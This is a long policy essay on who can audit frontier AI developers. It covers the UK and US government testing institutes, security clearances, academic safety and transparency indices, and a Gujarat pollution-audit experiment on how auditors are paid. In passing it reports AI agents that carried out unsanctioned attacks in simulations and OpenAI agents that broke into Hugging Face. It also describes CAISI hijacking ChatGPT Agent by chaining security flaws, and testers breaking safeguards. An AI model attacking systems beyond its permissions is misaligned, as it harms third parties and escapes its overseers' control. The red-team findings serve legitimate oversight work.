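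AISI's clearest advantage over a private auditor is its access to classified information. Its staff work inside government, where they can obtain clearance and design tests around what intelligence agencies know about weapons programmes and hostile states' hackers. Its director, Adam Beaumont, previously worked at GCHQ. The drawback is that outsiders can't check conclusions based on classified evidence.

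AISI is larger than the nonprofits but still has to choose which models to test. In 2024 it said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model, and it picked models partly by the computing power used to train them. In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, while AISI's highest-risk hacking tests were on hold after the August accident. AISI tested the model that week, presumably without those tests. A country with a second qualified tester could have turned to it for them.

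### Promoting an industry while examining it

AISI takes no fees from developers, so none of them can threaten its income. A company can't replace it for writing a harsh report, as X replaced FTI, but it can stop giving AISI models to test. It is harder to judge whether the government's other interests in these companies compromise AISI's independence.

AISI's parent department is also responsible for helping Britain's technology industry grow. In July 2025, while AISI was trying to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, the technology secretary signed a memorandum with Sam Altman that covered possible investment in British data centres and the use of AI in public services. The department had made an agreement with Anthropic that February. AISI has its own research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A damaging finding about any of these companies could embarrass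 a minister who had recently appeared in public with its chief executive.

The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress divided the jobs in 1974 and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AISI grants no licences, so any leniency would do less direct harm, but it could still affect what the public hears. When the *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported in a single sentence the finding that every system remained vulnerable and that "huge strides are being made".

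AISI's conduct is the best reply to the concern that it might go easy on developers to keep its access to their models. On September 28, 2026, while its access to new American models was in doubt, AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. If AISI had been trying to please OpenAI, it could have waited a few weeks. Britain also hopes to sell AI assurance abroad, and a reputation for flattering companies would damage that business.

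The conflict is probably sharpest over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. No title or summary on AISI's public list of its work from February 2024 to October 2026 names a Google model, though several name models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because the pooled results may include Google's models and Google can publish AISI's findings itself. A report on a named Google model would easily dispel the suspicion.

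Politics has also changed AISI's mandate. Its early work included bias, and one test found that a model recommended diplomacy as a career to a teenager with affluent parents 93% of the time, but only 13% of the time when the parents were less well off. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A minister could narrow the remit again, but has no such power over METR. In defence of the change, developers' safety frameworks mainly cover biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and AISI still studies how chatbots persuade people and inform voters.

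Its staff have ties to developers too. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced that Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, was joining as a research director. Irving is now chief scientist. AISI pays less than the private sector, so a developer is an obvious next employer for anyone who leaves. As elsewhere in the field, AISI would lose much of its expertise if it excluded people with such ties. Civil service rules can delay a senior official's move to a company or attach conditions to it. Most nonprofits would have to write this protection into their own contracts.

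## United States government testing and the need for security clearance

AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the term "artificial intelligence" replaced, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises, and CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

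### What CAISI tests

CAISI, like AISI, tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

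CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations of AI risks to national security. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. Loss of control is not among the examples, and the mandate does not include checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework.

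CAISI's testers are skilled. In 2025 they found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI. OpenAI reported that the attack took over the computer the agent was using about half the time, and that the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI also develops tests with private companies. Scale AI, which builds evaluations for companies and governments, worked with it on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk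 compared with the benefit. The government chose the subject, and Scale withheld the questions so that developers could not train on them.

The arrangement brings in skills the government lacks, but it also creates a conflict of interest, because Meta, whose models CAISI might want to test, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that gave intelligence and security agencies a larger role in testing AI models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) links the change in policy to the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In an earlier draft, the administration asked companies for 90 days of access to new models before release. After complaints from industry, it reduced the request to no more than 30 days in the final order.

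Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its new model crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners, who can use the model to strengthen their defences.

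The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for setting this up. They must consult NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI or specify who will run the tests. The NSA's director decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

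Thirty days is enough time to run useful tests, but not to audit a company's safety practices. The order also defines covered models only by their hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was bad at hacking but could give good guidance on biological weapons.

Companies take part voluntarily. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, and notes that the order provides no new money. Staff may also be hard to find. The order relies on the government's new scheme for recruiting technologists to supply extra cybersecurity specialists, but Defense One reports that the scheme had brought in only ten people by late May.

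The order's section on frontier models says only that it does not authorise mandatory licences for AI models, though the order is often described as banning them. It leaves agencies' other legal powers alone, so an agency can still require a licence where another law allows it. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from other users, so it switched the models off for everyone.

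On June 26 the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, another developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. That cooperation seems less voluntary given that the government had just shown it could impose a licence requirement.

### A framework few people have read

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The large developers have read it, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that developers of open-source models were largely left out.

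Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed the letter first, and both the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress supported it. The signatories accepted that national security might justify withholding some passages, but they wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. This was partly because Congress was writing its own AI laws and partly because a framework known only to the biggest companies could entrench those companies.

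The campaign has not succeeded so far. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House then declined to produce key documents. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments, which became a practical question when AISI temporarily lost access in September.

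In June, government officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* story. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had usefully exposed security flaws in Chinese models.

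CAISI did publish again that summer, but the models it assessed, GLM-5.2 and (jointly with AISI) Kimi K3, are both Chinese. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and asked why it had removed documents about its agreements with American companies. For now, Americans can learn more from their government about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American models, unless the American developer chooses to publish CAISI's findings.

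### What clearance lets an auditor judge

Some of this secrecy is justified, because for a few parts of a safety audit, an auditor needs classified information to tell whether a safeguard works.

If a developer trains a filter to block help with biological weapons, any competent biologist can check whether it stops requests for well-known dangerous techniques. But the filter also has to let through ordinary laboratory questions, and a few of those may concern the problem that held up a past weapons programme. Governments know more about such programmes than they have published, so an auditor without clearance might see the filter let one of these questions through and not recognise the danger.

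Testing models for nuclear weapons information also raises a legal problem. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it is created, even if its author never worked for the government. An auditor without a security clearance who asked a model for such information would not know whether the answer was right, and if it was, might have no legal authority to keep it.

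A developer may rely on a monitor that looks for signs that a foreign state's hackers are using its model. Intelligence agencies may recognise a particular group by habits they keep secret so that the group doesn't learn how it was caught. An auditor who knows only the published habits can test the monitor only against attacks that show those habits. An uncleared auditor also cannot check whether the NSA correctly placed a model above or below the threshold, because the benchmark is classified.

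A security clearance does not help an auditor establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether managers overruled a worried engineer, or whether the model weights were poorly guarded. A law that required every member of an audit team to hold a clearance would exclude many good auditors, even though only a small part of the work requires one.

### How people and organisations get cleared

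In the United States, a person can apply for a security clearance only if sponsored by an employer that needs classified information. The applicant fills in a long form about past homes and jobs, money, drug use, and foreign relatives and contacts. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. In early 2025, a contractor's employee typically waited about eight months for a Top Secret clearance. The Energy Department runs its own clearance system for nuclear weapons information. Even someone with the right clearance can see only the information that a particular task requires.

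Organisations need a clearance too. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the organisation, usually for a contract that involves classified information. The government then examines the organisation's owners, income and foreign ties. Senior managers need personal clearances, and the organisation needs approved premises to store classified material.

Getting clearance is a lot to ask of a nonprofit as small as METR. It would at least have to explain its funding from AISI, which is part of a foreign government. Clearance could also interfere with METR's main product, public reports, because people with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit related writing to the government before publishing it.

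Foreign staff face a higher barrier, since only American citizens can normally hold a clearance. The government can grant a foreigner with rare skills limited access, but not to Top Secret or nuclear weapons information. AI research depends heavily on immigrants, so an evaluator's best person for a task may be ineligible.

The restrictions can also reach unclassified work. Mayer Brown notes that the June export directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, whom the government exempted two weeks later for Mythos 5. An outside evaluator that was not a trusted partner would presumably have needed a licence for its foreign staff. The American Institute of Physics reported that the House of Representatives had passed a defence bill barring certain foreign nationals from non-public areas of the Energy Department's laboratories, but the Senate had not yet acted.

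A clearance also makes an auditor dependent on the government, which can revoke it. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. An audit firm that relied on cleared staff would have that example in mind before criticising the government's own testing.

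### Cleared partners

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, offers a way round some of these problems. Anthropic put a version of Claude on a Top Secret system, where NNSA experts could test what information it could provide. The agency then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power or medicine. The list was sensitive but not classified, so Anthropic's engineers could use it without clearances.

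They built a classifier from the list, tested it on artificial conversations and refined it with the agency's advice. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests and was already in use on real traffic. The work was useful because it turned secret knowledge into something that people without clearances could apply.

NNSA helped design the safeguard, so the work was joint development rather than an audit. A different group of cleared experts should evaluate the safeguard, ideally using test conversations that neither Anthropic nor the original team has seen. The published accuracy figure also does not measure how well the classifier would perform against someone trying to evade it.

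The Federation of American Scientists suggests finding such experts at federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, which the Pentagon would appoint to assess models under the June order. These centres already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The extra layer would take time, but less than building a new organisation.

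In a wider audit, a lead auditor without clearance could hire a national laboratory or another cleared subcontractor for the classified questions. The subcontractor would test the safeguard in a secure setting and give the lead an unclassified conclusion, along with whatever it could disclose about the method. The lead would have to take much of this on trust and should say so in the published opinion. This would weaken the audit only slightly if it affected three questions out of a hundred.

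### The government as customer, promoter and opponent

A research centre that depends on Pentagon funding is independent of developers but not of the Pentagon, which has been fighting one developer, Anthropic, in court. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label can shut a company out of defence work, and Congress created it mainly to prevent sabotage by foreign adversaries.

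In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

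The government has a serious argument, because an army cannot easily rely on a tool that its supplier might alter or restrict during an operation, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how the armed forces behave. A large customer also has a strong reason to find a product's faults before depending on it.

But a customer may see a safeguard as a fault. The Pentagon objected to limits that Anthropic thought necessary. A developer's control over its models worried the appeals court, but it also lets the developer repair safeguards after release, as OpenAI did when AISI kept breaking its protections. A safety auditor would normally want the developer to keep that control.

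The government also promotes the industry. CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. When Vice President JD Vance presented September's accord with the industry, he praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A finding that an American model was badly protected would be awkward for officials who want other countries to buy it.

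The parts of the government that do these jobs are only partly separate. Defenders could point out that CAISI did not designate Anthropic and that NIST has a long record of careful measurement. But the NSA, whose director decides which models the June order covers, is part of the Pentagon, and Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, signed the export directive against Anthropic.

CAISI's appointments add to the doubt. In April 2026, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was chosen to lead it but was out within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it had decided on a different direction. Concern about a director who had just left a developer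 would be reasonable, but a published cooling-off rule for every company would have addressed it. Without such a rule, the decision is hard to distinguish from hostility to one company. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director would lead CAISI in the meantime.

None of this proves that CAISI or the NSA has slanted a test, but outsiders could not tell if either had. If the government reported that Claude's safeguards were dangerously weak, Anthropic could plausibly call the finding retaliation, and if it approved a favoured supplier, rivals could call that a reward. Publishing the criteria would help, as would letting a second body with security clearance repeat the tests. AISI is the obvious candidate, if the White House lets it keep its access.

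## University researchers who grade developers from outside

University researchers working from outside a developer can judge it without anyone's consent. Two projects do this regularly. A panel of mostly academics grades companies' safety practices for the AI Safety Index. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many other products run.

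### The AI Safety Index

Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chooses the reviewers and gathers the evidence, but the reviewers decide the grades. Six of the seven hold university posts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager of Oxford, who worked with Thurnherr on the criteria for dividing up evaluations. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says all seven volunteered.

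The institute sorts its evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it comes from public documents, such as the reports companies publish with new models, and some comes from a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered this year's survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The previous edition covered eight companies, five of which took part in the survey, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

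Reviewers grade only the domains they know about and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

Take OpenAI's grade for risk assessment, the domain closest to a safety audit. The reviewers had six kinds of evidence, mostly about GPT-5.5:

- OpenAI had tested the model for dangerous skills in biology, hacking and AI research, and for deception, but reported no tests of manipulation.
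- It explained in some detail how it had tried to get the model to show its full abilities.
- It reported no controlled trial of whether the model helps people cause harm.
- It reported no independent review of its own evaluations.
- Outside testers, including Apollo Research, SecureBio, AISI and CAISI, had up to three weeks with early versions. They needed OpenAI's approval to publish what they found before release, and they finished only after OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely.
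- OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards.

On the institute's scale, a B means robust assessments with limited external review, and a C means partial assessments with little external input. The reviewers' grades averaged C+. Two reviewers said OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, so the missing trials and the lack of independent review probably lowered the grade. Outsiders can't confirm this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and the reviewers set their own weights.

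| Domain | OpenAI's grade | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | C | 2.0 |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | 2.3 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | C | 2.0 |
| Information sharing | B− | 2.7 |

These values average 2.10, but OpenAI's published score is 2.28, apparently because the institute averages the exact domain scores and rounds down only when it assigns letters. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI gets a C overall on the scorecard, but it gets a C+ in the text of the same report. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the scores average a few people's opinions and 0.02 points below the cutoff is a meaningless difference.

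Anthropic ranked first with a score of 2.66 (C+), and Google DeepMind ranked third with 2.01 (C). Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The ranking is probably more reliable at the top and bottom than in the middle.

### What the panel could not see

The Future of Life Institute concedes it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also cannot easily tell a company that does little about safety from one that discloses little. It did not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish enough to judge.

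The evidence cutoff was June 3, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. An earlier visit by an auditor might not have prevented the attack either, but an auditor could have asked how OpenAI isolated its agents during hacking tests, while the reviewers had only what OpenAI had chosen to write about it.

They could also miss public evidence. The risk-assessment sheet lists no independent review of Anthropic's evaluations, and one reviewer wrote that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". On May 8, however, METR had published its review of Anthropic's February risk report. The omission may be because the sheet covers Claude Opus 4.7 and METR's review covered Opus 4.6. Even so, a reader of the Index would not learn that an outsider had checked part of Anthropic's case.

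Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute. A company can earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A campaigning group can reasonably want both, but an auditor would need criteria that a developer could accept without supporting the auditor's campaign.

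### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) relies much less on opinion. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it. Two team members separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the remaining 138 cases by discussion.

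Companies earn points for disclosing information, regardless of its content. A developer that publishes a reckless threshold for acceptable risk gets the same point as one that publishes a cautious threshold. This makes the scoring easier to check, but a high score doesn't mean a company is safe.

The team invited 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did, half as many as the year before. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company explained that its staff were too busy, and another that it didn't consider itself an AI developer. The team used public sources to compile reports for six companies that had not taken part, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

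For those six, the researchers also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that only an expert could recognise as irrelevant. Anthropic's model helped collect evidence about Anthropic. METR had a more serious version of this problem when it used an OpenAI model to study OpenAI's agents.

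Every company saw its draft score and could contest it. Companies clarified or corrected an average of 19 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. This review must have removed some mistakes, but it also favours companies willing to spend time on it.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues see this as a real decline, and some companies did stop publishing information they used to disclose. But 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the team made several others stricter, so part of the fall probably reflects a harder test.

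The gaps in disclosure limit what any outsider can conclude about safety. Only four of the 13 companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at the same time, and only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't rule out that a good result partly reflects memorised answers.

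### A university team inside Meta

To audit safety practices, academics would need to see what companies don't publish. A university team has already tried this at a company that now builds frontier models. In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) let 17 outside academics, led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, study how its platforms affected that year's American election. The academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over their papers, but company researchers handled the raw data.

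The project also appointed an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against copying the arrangement, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst later argued that temporary changes to Facebook's news feed during one experiment could have affected the results.

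A consortium of universities auditing frontier AI developers could copy the academics' control over publication and the appointment of an observer. It would also need its own access to the data and a right to hear about any change to the system it was testing. California's new scheme for AI auditors allows for academic institutions, but that legal status would not solve the practical problems.

### What universities would have to change

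Academics are supposed to publish, and many universities have rules that protect their ability to do so. Stanford, for example, generally refuses research that its staff must keep secret or that excludes foreign members of the university. Confidential audits would be hardest on doctoral students, who might spend a year on one and then find that the developer had redacted evidence they needed for their thesis. A consortium could hire permanent staff for confidential work, though it would then look more like a university-affiliated version of METR.

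Foreign students earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science. American export rules largely exempt research results that a university is free to publish, but the university can lose that exemption if a sponsor must approve publication. The exemption would not cover a restricted model itself, so foreign students might have been unable to work on Anthropic's Mythos last summer, whatever the contract said. Classified work, which is generally closed to foreign students, would have to go to separate university-run centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

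Academic work is often slow. The 2025 Transparency Index took a year, and a journal published the paper by Wan and colleagues in 2026. The team assessed o3, OpenAI's flagship in May 2025, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the scores came out in December. The first papers from the Facebook project took almost three years. The Safety Index came out about a month after its panel received the evidence, so universities can work quickly if nobody has to run experiments or wait for a journal.

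An audit also takes a lot of computing power. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days, more than many university laboratories could spend in a year. The US government runs a pilot programme that gives academics computing resources, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that agreed to contribute to it.

Legal liability may be the least familiar problem. A professor who signs an opinion that a model is safe could be sued by people the model later harms. Some developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and the Transparency Index includes a point for disclosing such a policy. That promise helps a researcher who finds a jailbreak, but it doesn't protect the professor from lawsuits by other people. Accounting firms insure themselves against claims like this. A university would have to decide whether to accept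 liability for the professor's opinion, and its lawyers might well advise against it.

### Tenure and developers' money

The case for academics is still strong. A large university employs virologists, computer scientists, statisticians, lawyers and people who study how organisations fail, so it could staff almost every part of an audit, while the nonprofits have to borrow many of these specialists. A tenured professor can publish a damning report without losing their job, and a university doesn't sell a competing chatbot or resell the developer's. Universities also train students who could become auditors.

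Tenure protects a professor's salary but not the grants that pay for students and equipment. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI faculty at four leading universities and found that most of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. A developer may therefore already be funding the colleagues of an academic who audits it, though the study predates the boom in frontier AI and doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

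The Safety Index encourages such funding, because one of its indicators measures how much companies support outside safety research through money, mentoring and access to models. The Future of Life Institute reports that this support helped Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score higher than the other companies on existential safety. Outside researchers need the support, but each new grant makes it harder to find an academic with no ties to the company.

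The institute has its own ties to two of the developers it grades. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Anthropic ranked first and xAI failed, so the grades aren't evidence that the institute simply favours developers it has ties to. An auditor would still have to disclose both ties.

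Academics may have business interests too. Percy Liang, one of the people behind the Transparency Index, co-founded Together AI, which sells access to open models, including some from companies the Index grades. Again there is no sign of favouritism, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored below average.

Younger researchers rarely have tenure, and developers are among their most likely employers. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the Transparency Index, started a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclosed this, stated that the team had finalised the scores before he started, and had a colleague review his contributions. That was sensible for a public index, but an auditor with access to Google's secrets, or those of its rivals, would also need a cooling-off period.

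Rules that limit an auditor's income from one client are hard to apply to a university. A developer's grant might be a tiny fraction of Stanford's budget but half the budget of the laboratory doing the audit, so the limit should apply to the laboratory. Illinois's new law forbids an audit if either side has a financial interest in the other. A broad reading could exclude a university whose endowment owns shares in Alphabet, even if nobody on the audit team knew about them. A consortium could assign each audit to members without ties to that developer, but developers are most eager to fund and recruit from the laboratories that know most about frontier models.

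## Who pays the auditor, and the pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

Every candidate so far depends on somebody's money: METR on donors, the accounting firms on clients, AISI on taxpayers and academics on grants. It is hard to prove that money biases an auditor's findings, because outsiders rarely know what an honest report would have contained. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists could check auditors' reports by measuring the pollution themselves. Brundage and colleagues cite their experiment as one of the few tests of a different way of paying auditors.

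### An audit system nobody trusted

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's dirtier factories to submit an annual environmental audit. An audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules contained safeguards familiar to anyone drafting a law on AI audits. Auditors needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

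But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about $480, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator suspected this, but "we had no proof," one official says in a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

### What the economists changed

The proof came from Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years, 2009 and 2010, on all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 factories under the ordinary system and put 233 under a new one, which differed in four ways:

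- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool. The researchers had raised the money, so none of it came from the factory.
- Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced and re-tested a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the fee varied from $700 to $1,050 depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-tests.

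Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of factories under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. To detect false reports, they compared the engineers' readings with the auditors' readings for the same pollutant at the same spot.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the re-tests found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where the re-tests found only 19%. If the factories had been aiming for that band, the re-tests would have shown the same cluster.

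Across all pollutants, 56% of re-tests were within the legal limits, but auditors reported that about 85% of readings were. The new system cut this gap of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-tests.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at factories under the new system than at factories under the old one. Honest firms replacing dishonest ones therefore can't explain the improvement.

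Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for much of the overall difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they think those readings were genuine.

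The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely shut down factories that were slightly over a limit, but it threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

### Which part did the work

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the re-tests together and had too few factories to test them separately, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but only at factories under the new system. This suggests that the bonus helped, although there was no randomly chosen group without it for comparison.

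They also argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-tests can just keep the money. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some re-testing. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

The Gujarat experiment therefore does not prove that auditors should be paid from a common pool. The state has adopted only some of the reforms it tested. Since 2015 its software has assigned auditors at random for a fixed fee, which factories now pay. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator had still not introduced on-site re-tests, and we can infer little from the 80% figure about a system without them. Two other states studied the model and kept their old rules. India's national rules of 2025 also assign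 auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

### The same problem in credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and borrowers usually pay for their own ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get a top rating for a bundle of mortgages from one agency could try another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with AI developers' freedom to choose their evaluators.

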